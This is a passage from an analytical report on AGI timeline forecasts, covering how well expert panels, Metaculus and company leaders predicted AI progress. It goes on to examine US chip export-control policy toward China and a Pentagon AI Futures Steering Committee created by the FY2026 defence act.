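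Critics, including titotal, who had also found the mistakes in the *AI 2027* model, objected that the panellists had predicted a share of votes, which does not show how likely they thought the rapid scenario was. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute accepted the objection and changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

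A second criticism was that panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. In that scenario, AI does about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load the dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that these panellists could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both points may be right, but panellists who disagree that much about what a description means are answering different questions.

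The AGI question in wave 8 also depends on what panellists will say in future, but it avoids the first problem because respondents give a probability and a year directly. The year is when they expect a majority opinion to form, which might be some time after the system appears.

### Metaculus and the model Ferrari

Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, has had a question open since 2020 about the first "general AI system". To count, a single system must do four things:

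1. Pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can use text, images and audio and try hard to expose the machine.
2. Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from ordinary instructions.
3. Score at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions.
4. Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

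In mid-2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a median date of 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. In February 2025, the median had been April 2030, with a 25% chance by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. The forecasters had become more certain, mainly by assigning less probability to the earliest and latest dates, and their median had moved seven months later. Over roughly the same period, LEAP's experts came to expect more from AI.

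Metaculus's median is about 20 years earlier than LEAP's. Their definitions differ, and neither is stricter in every respect. One demonstration can satisfy Metaculus, whereas LEAP's system has to beat strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. But Metaculus requires the AI to be able to build a model Ferrari, while LEAP requires no robot. An AI could take over AI research, the milestone that matters most to the AI Futures Project, without being able to build the car. The institute also chose LEAP's members for their standing in their fields, while Metaculus's forecasters volunteered, and people who volunteer to forecast AGI may be more inclined to think that it is near.

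Smaller groups on the site have forecast the policies that others base on such dates. The median forecast from 91 people was that a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" would launch in February 2028, within the period that Aschenbrenner predicted. But 97 forecasters gave only an 11% chance that a government project would develop the first AGI. Together these forecasts suggest that a crash programme is fairly likely to start but unlikely to develop AGI first, though neither figure deserves much weight with so few forecasters.

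### How accurate the groups have been

It is too early to judge the accuracy of forecasts for 2047 or 2050, but the same kinds of people have also made short-term forecasts, and the target dates for many of those have passed.

In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people made predictions about the end of 2025 roughly a year in advance. Epoch AI later analysed these predictions. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third. The first seven rows of the table show this group's results.

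LEAP's experts were less accurate about coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a test of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately, though this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, so luck may have played some part. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

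| Forecasters | What they forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Research engineering (RE-Bench), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| AI Digest survey | Hacking exercises (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Using a computer (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 73% |
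| AI Digest survey | Hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |
| LEAP experts | Very hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | 33% by December 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
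| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | January 2026 | Still open in mid-2026 |

Most errors in forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue were underestimates. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that experts did somewhat better. He offers an explanation based on his own mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a midpoint between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, so the equivalent gain for a model at 10% is to 20%, not to 12%.

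The revenue error is harder to explain. The AI Digest survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it to $6.4 billion and assuming threefold growth would still have given only about $19 billion. Threefold growth was the high end of what forecasters expected, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

One miss directly concerned national security. The AI Digest forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, but OpenAI's definition also covered meaningful help to people with basic training. This is the "malicious mentor" that Mitre described to the Senate.

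Forecasters have also been too early. An easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, concerns a system that must, among other things, do the maths section of the SAT from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of an old video game. The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026, down from October 2042 a year before. The median had moved later, to December 2026, by December 2024 and to September 2027 by mid-2026. Someone has to show that one system can do everything on the list, and a company has little reason to spend time on an old video game, so the delay may reflect a lack of testing more than a lack of ability. Forecasters also overestimated how much Americans would worry about AI. According to Todd, most were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

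#### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest error was about mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, according to VentureBeat, researchers thought AI would need 27 years, or until 2050, to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. A year later the estimate was about 2054. Both dates are later than the estimates for machines doing *every* task, 2047 and 2042, even though those tasks include solving mathematical problems. Different people answered different questions, but their forecasts as a group were inconsistent.

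In August and September 2025, 277 experts surveyed for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The median estimate was 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

Less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI had a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. It had been training a new model since 28 August 2026, and on 1 September it heard rumours that two of the problems had been solved. OpenAI then set groups of cooperating AI agents to work on all the open problems. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that around 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow,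 can break down under extreme conditions.

An event in 2026 is consistent with a 60% chance by the end of 2040. How much it should have surprised the panel depends on the chance implied for the first year, which is about 6% if the chance is the same every year. For the most optimistic quarter of the panel it is at least 10%, and for the most pessimistic quarter about 2% or less. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel on other mathematical questions, had given 7% by the end of 2027. A panel that answers dozens of questions should see a few 6% events, so one doesn't discredit the panel. But this one fits with the other errors, and Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October.

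#### What the record says about AGI dates

Epoch AI found that, among the AI Digest forecasters, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate about 2025. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Accuracy on the 2025 benchmarks therefore didn't show which group had the better view of the next decade. This complicates the case for moving every panel's AGI date earlier by a fixed amount.

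The skill of superforecasters has a similar limit. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, but LEAP asks them about events more than 20 years ahead. The AI systems that have now caught up with them have the same limit. One won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, against hundreds of entrants, on questions that resolved within the season.

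The panels' forecasting errors matter most for people who predicted a late date for AGI because they expected slow progress in the areas the panels forecast. An expert who predicted AGI in 2050 because they thought AI would need until 2030 to solve a third of the hard programming problems should now choose an earlier date. Experts who never thought such tests measured progress towards AGI have much less reason to change their dates.

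### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the leading AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz counts him among the people who revised their dates after METR's report on Anthropic, but a major reason for his change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

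AI went from solving hard mathematics problems with known answers to having new ideas in about a year. This is good evidence that the gap between the two is smaller than Todd and many people with late AGI forecasts had expected. It is weaker evidence about AI research, which also depends on experiments that need scarce chips. Patel's two-year forecast therefore assumes, like the faster runs of the AI Futures Model, that better ideas can make up for a limited supply of experiments.

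Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, is the best-known of the forecasters who follow the technical evidence closely and expect AGI late. Epoch AI uses him as its example of someone whose dates are late because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to real progress, not because he expects scores to rise slowly. A year of record benchmark scores is therefore little evidence against his forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on 27 November, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

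In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, within the present presidential term. An official who chose him as the sceptic on an advisory panel would still hear that forecast. LEAP's median expert, answering in the spring about a less demanding milestone, gave roughly the same chance for 2039.

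## Company forecasts and the argument for chip export controls

The leaders of AI companies mostly give earlier dates than the expert panels, and they give them directly to governments. In March 2025, when the White House science office was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and asked for several measures, including tighter controls on chip exports.

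Anthropic stated this forecast with three different degrees of confidence. The sentence above would be true even if the company saw only a 10% chance. Elsewhere in the same document, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before January 2029. In a post on its website, it said "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. None of the three statements includes a probability. Only the forecast in the post will be clearly right or wrong by the spring of 2027.

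Anthropic asked the government to put export controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had made for sale to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in large amounts. Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting datacentres with more than 50,000 American chips. It asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls.

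Anthropic also made requests about government testing of AI models, security at AI companies and electricity. It expected that training a single leading model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, and it proposed a national target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by the same year. Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 and 2028 imply that training such a model would take about 3 gigawatts in 2027. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but it continued to call for strict export controls.

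### Testing the 2025 definition

Anthropic defined powerful AI by four properties, which makes its forecast easier to check than most.

The hardest criterion is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 would be the achievement of a career for any mathematician. In computer security, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The evidence is weaker for biology and engineering. Anthropic's website has an article on protein design and analytical chemistry beside its later policy paper, *2028* (2026). The article describes Claude as helping life scientists work faster, which is useful but not Nobel-level biology.

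The models come close to passing the next test, which is to use every interface available to a person doing digital work. They handle text, sound and video, browse the web and control a mouse and keyboard. At the end of 2025, the best of them could do 73% of the tasks on a standard computer-use benchmark.

Powerful AI should also work autonomously on complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks", asking for clarification as a very capable employee would. OpenAI's agents worked autonomously for days on Navier–Stokes, where a computer could check the proof. But in October they failed about two-thirds of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them, so they did not seem to perform like a highly capable employee.

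The last property is the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools "through digital connections". The equipment only needs a software interface. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had designed experiments that cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

On a strict reading, powerful AI had not arrived by early December 2026, mainly because models fell short in biology, engineering and long projects. Companies' unreleased models may do better. On mathematics, however, the forecast was much closer than those of the expert panels. AI Impacts' respondents had expected to wait until the 2050s.

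### What other company leaders have said

Other leaders have also given dates, for milestones that differ a good deal.

| Source | Statement made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person | Probably 2025, within two years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
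| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Transformative AI | By 2028 |

Only Hassabis gives a probability. Musk moved his date back by more than a year in the 21 months between his two statements, so by his own account the milestone had come only a little closer. Altman's phrase is vague, since 2,000 days from September 2024 ends in March 2030 and 3,000 days ends in December 2032.

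OpenAI's 2028 date is a target, which a company may set partly to motivate its staff or impress investors. OpenAI also set an earlier target, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it says it met on time. OpenAI judged this itself, but its published success rates show what it meant by an intern. The 2028 goal is similar to the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, which the group now expects in 2027.

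Anthropic's later date is consistent with its earlier forecast, because a system that arrives in early 2027 will also have arrived by 2028. But the new wording gives the company about another year before anyone can say it was wrong.

### Why the date matters for export controls

Anthropic's *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, so China does not match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic asks the government to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign datacentres and restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly. It also wants measures against distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

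Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the usual objection that bans force Chinese chipmakers to improve, while sales keep China dependent on American technology, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If he is right, controls help the United States now but hurt it later, so their value depends on when AGI arrives.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose Chinese companies would have a quarter of American companies' computing power if they could buy chips freely, but have only a sixteenth under controls, and that the controls spur Chinese chipmaking enough to double this smaller fraction every two years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and both countries have equally good algorithms, a rival with a tenth of the computing power is a year behind. The American lead in months is therefore 12 × log₁₀ of the ratio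 of American to Chinese computing power.

| Year AGI arrives | China's computing power under controls | US lead under controls | US lead with free sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1/16 of the US level | 14 months | 7 months |
| 2028 | 1/8 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2030 | 1/4 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2032 | 1/2 | 4 months | 7 months |

In this example, export controls help if AGI arrives before 2030 and do harm if it arrives later. An official who accepted Anthropic's dates would keep the controls, but one who accepted the 2050 date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts might not.

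Anthropic disputes the assumption that China is catching up in chips. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that China began its huge investments in chipmaking years before the controls, and that Chinese factories still lack the most advanced lithography machines. If China's share keeps shrinking, the crossover in the table never happens and the AGI date matters much less.

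Two years of product plans are weak evidence about 2032, however, and the objection is about the later years. The free-sales column may also favor Huang's argument too much. Nvidia reported in August that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some of its H200 chips, which the United States had agreed to let it sell. A government that restricts purchases of foreign chips will probably build its own chip industry regardless of US export policy.

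Unlike controls on chips, controls on chipmaking equipment slow China's effort to catch up in chipmaking. They make more sense than a chip ban for an official who expects AGI in the 2030s, although they also give China a reason to develop its own equipment.

Very early dates also weaken the case for *new* controls. Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, and a rule takes time to write and enforce. If powerful AI had arrived in late 2026, a restriction introduced that autumn would have made almost no difference. New controls are most useful if AGI is a few years away, and Anthropic's choice of 2028 falls in that period.

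The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence and of ignoring evidence against its beliefs. The charge is too strong, since *2028* answers the main objection with figures. But neither of the two futures it describes includes the awkward case in which the United States tightens controls, transformative AI takes until the 2030s, and China has its own advanced chips by then.

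### From the Diffusion Framework to the rules of November 2026

The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip sales to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that important officials grew more concerned about AGI afterwards. In January 2025, in its last days, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended controls on advanced chips to the whole world. It divided countries into tiers, limited how many chips those in the middle tier could buy, and controlled the export of some model weights.

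Anthropic wanted to make the framework stricter. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic thought smugglers could take advantage of this. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In September The Wire China wrote that the new administration seemed more sceptical about AGI and cared more about keeping the world on American technology.

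Nothing replaced it for the next 18 months. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company could not legally buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in the summer. Around the start of 2026, it approved sales of the more powerful H200, provided that American buyers had enough.

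Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the date when the present rule took effect. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Exporters anywhere need a licence to supply advanced chips to a datacentre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power.
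- If a datacentre won't say enough about its customers, the supplier has to assume that it needs a licence.
- Almost all shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American companies.
- Datacentres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get permission, which takes them to mid-February 2027.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of a chip's power. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than half the number a middle-tier buyer could once order without a licence. However, BIS will consider applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it grants.

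The rule grants one of the main requests in *2028*, but it also formally abolishes the old framework. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this removes the control on model weights. Companies can now export a trained model more easily than the chips used to train it, though Anthropic had asked for controls on model weights in 2025.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) calls the chips "super intelligence (SI)" chips, using the administration's new name for AI, but gives no date for AGI. Its stated reason is that companies were using foreign datacentres to get around existing restrictions. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) points to more immediate pressures from President Trump's meeting with President Xi the same week and from reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. The administration has loosened and tightened the controls in response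 to trade, diplomacy and scandal, and there is little sign that a forecast influenced any of these decisions.

Some evidence already supports both effects that the timing argument assumes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI delayed new models because it had lost access to advanced chips. It also describes DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips.

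### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead range from about three months to more than a year. Epoch AI's capability index showed a gap of about four months when the AI Futures Project checked it in August 2026, but the index's average gap is about seven months. The Pentagon estimates a lead of six to twelve months.

Part of the difference comes from the date of measurement. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July, just after its release, and ninth by September. Suppose a Chinese company releases a new model every six months, and each one matches what American companies had released four months earlier. The gap is four months on the day of release and ten months just before the next one, so a measurement taken soon after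 a release understates the seven-month average.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese lag at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, because DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. A month later, on a broader index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model scored 65, a lag of 28%. Neither percentage translates directly into months, because a two-point gap near the top of a test could take a long time to close.

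Most comparisons also use model release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the US lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies release theirs quickly. It adds about two months to account for this, bringing the lead to about nine months, in the middle of the Pentagon's range.

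ChinaTalk also reports an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, of how far ahead American companies would be if Chinese companies could not learn from their models. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which IFP estimates from past trends would give them a lead of about 13 months. (The formula used for the table above gives 14.) IFP then estimates that learning from American models, known as distillation, reduces the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. The agreement is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates of its effect vary a good deal.

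Based on these figures, Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead seems ambitious, because even stopping distillation completely would only just achieve a 12-month lead. Anthropic says its latest defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies also save money by copying proven methods and by buying training data months later at a lower price, and export controls can't prevent either.

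In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people can use any gap to justify stricter controls, arguing that China is close if the gap is small or that the policy is working if it is large.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

The case for keeping a lead until AGI arrives is more urgent if China is trying to build it first. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a research institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to practical use (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Brookings also finds that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions.

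The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view and traces the idea through Communist Party documents back to the national AI plan of 2017. Much of this depends on how the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* is translated. It can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", which would describe any modern chatbot. Many official uses make sense with the weaker meaning, so counting them does not show that the leadership wants to build a machine that matches people at everything.

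The Chinese state does fund some research aimed at AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that leading state-funded institutes are exploring a different route to it, in which an AI with values set by the Communist Party learns by acting in a real environment. Comparing language models would not reveal progress on this route, and controls on the chips used to train those models might not slow it.

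The most recent study, *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not its "North Star". This fits the evidence better than the claim that China is in a national race to AGI or that it is completely indifferent. It also strengthens Mitre's objection that an American crash programme might spur China to race.

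China's focus on applications does less to weaken the argument for export controls. Chinese companies build models close to the frontier whatever their government's ultimate goal, and those models can find software vulnerabilities whether or not anyone calls them AGI. The shortage of chips may also be one reason for the focus on applications. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. If the shortage is a reason, China might show more interest in AGI once it had enough chips.

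### Who gains from the dates

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives to its models, distillation lets competitors copy its work, and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers, including Anthropic. The belief that powerful AI is a year or two away also helps AI companies raise money.

A company's self-interest is a reason to check its forecast, but it doesn't explain why forecasts differ between companies. Hassabis has similar commercial reasons to promise AGI soon but gives a later date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, which would cost the company revenue. METR's independent study found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

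Nvidia has the opposite interest. Huang has described China as a $50 billion market that is "effectively closed" to American companies. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he rejected the idea that the next few years are especially critical, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. His case for selling to China depends on a claim like this, because if AGI were two years away, it would hardly matter whether Chinese buyers still depended on Nvidia in 2035.

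Transformer finds a contradiction in Huang's position. He said that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, but also that China already has plenty of computing power for training the most advanced models. Selling China better chips would help it train stronger models, whereas Nvidia is not losing much of a market if China does not need the chips.

By December Huang's position sounded more moderate. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. This concedes that an advantage in computing power matters, but leaves open how big it should be. Transformer accepts that there are good arguments for selling China chips no better than Huawei's best. Such sales would take customers from Huawei without giving China much that it couldn't make itself,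 so they could make sense whether AGI is near or far.

The committee was more concerned with enforcement. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators from both parties question Huang about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. If smugglers can get large numbers of chips into China, the American advantage is smaller than it appears from official sales figures, and better enforcement would be more useful than another rule.

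Transformer's best reply to Huang would be just as strong if AGI were decades away. A lead of about seven months gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before other countries, or criminals using freely available models, have the same abilities. Anthropic reports that, with early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

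## The Pentagon's AGI committee and what security practitioners expect

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officials who will study AI that approaches or reaches AGI. The order, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), is part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Congress gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to create the committee and until 31 January 2027 to report its findings.

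### From Rounds's bill to the defence act

The provision closely follows *S. 2604*, a bill Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. The Senate passed its version of the defence act in October, and leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated the final text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The final text keeps Rounds's deadlines and list of members but changes the AGI committee's emphasis.

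| Subject | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| AI's progress | Its current trajectory towards AGI | Its forecast trajectory over several time horizons |
| Rivals | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
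| Adoption | A strategy for adopting AGI, with new ways to pay for it | A strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with ways for people to override it |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's bill treated AGI mainly as something the department would acquire, perhaps with purchase commitments or loan guarantees. Those were its closest resemblance to the Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended, and the final law drops them. The law instead gives the committee six duties:

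1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and for reducing its risks.
2. Analyse forecasts of the technologies that could lead to AGI, from today's leading models and agents to brain-inspired chips.
3. Assess where rivals are heading, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Work out how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect its commanders.
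5. Write a strategy for adopting such AI, with guardrails, measurable goals and estimates of the money and staff required.
6. Analyse the threat from rivals' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it.

The second and third duties effectively require a timeline forecast. Covering a wide range of technologies is sensible because Hannas and colleagues found that Chinese state institutes were exploring a route to AGI that does not depend on language models.

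The law names thirteen officials as members. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The others are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. These people control much of the Pentagon's spending, so they could act on what they learn. But the law does not include the under secretary for policy, who oversees defence strategy, or anyone from the CIA or the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips. The committee would need help from both agencies to judge China's progress.

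### AGI without a definition or a date

DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* relied on IBM's definition of AGI to explain the law to readers. That definition covers "any task", whereas Rounds's covered most cognitive tasks. Two committee members who agree about the technology could therefore disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

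The law's other test, AI "more advanced than any existing" system, is also ambiguous. If "existing" refers to December 2025, such AI is already here, because Claude Mythos Preview and the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were both well ahead of anything available then. If it refers to whatever exists when the committee meets, such AI will always be in the future. The second reading suits a committee meant to look ahead, but under it nobody could tell when the new policy should start to apply.

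Leaving out a date has advantages. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates four times since *AI 2027*, and a law built around any one of them would have looked outdated within months. Officials who expect AGI in 2028 and those who expect it in 2050 can both support a committee that studies several time horizons. The committee also costs little, like the preparations Mitre recommended when he described AGI's five problems to the Senate.

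The disadvantage is that the law gives officials no sense of urgency. The Pentagon plans its budget about five years ahead, so AGI in 2028 would affect the current plan and AGI in 2040 would not. The committee could fulfil its forecasting duty by describing a near, a middle and a distant future without saying how likely each one is. Congress could have avoided this without choosing a date itself. It could have asked for the probability that AI will reach a defined milestone by, say, 2028, 2030 and 2035, and for the evidence that would change those probabilities.

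Under the law, the committee ceases to exist on 31 December 2027. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project put the chance of AGI, as it defines the term, arriving before then at 35% to 65%. The committee might dissolve around the time AGI arrives, or years earlier. In June 2026 Representative Harrigan offered an amendment to the next year's defence bill that would make preparing for AGI a continuing duty of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

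### Whether the committee has met

It is unclear whether the committee has met. *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had created the committee or that it had met. The law does not require the department to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence that neither has happened. The first solid evidence of the committee's work may be the report due in January, which the Pentagon must publish except for any classified annex.

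If the Pentagon created the committee on time and it meets only as often as the law requires, it will have met three or four times before the report is due. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues warn that members this senior may delegate the work to subordinates, who could satisfy Congress with a report that postpones the difficult disagreements. They add that similar committees have sometimes spurred the Pentagon to act, for example on software and autonomous systems.

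In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks sent the defence secretary a list of questions for the committee, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked for the department's current estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI, and how well it could predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release. He also asked whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States would notice a secret Chinese datacentre from its power use, cooling or chip purchases. Banks wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow. He requested a staff briefing within 60 days, or by early May.

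These questions are much more specific than the law. A numerical answer to the question about the gap would also help settle the dispute over export controls.

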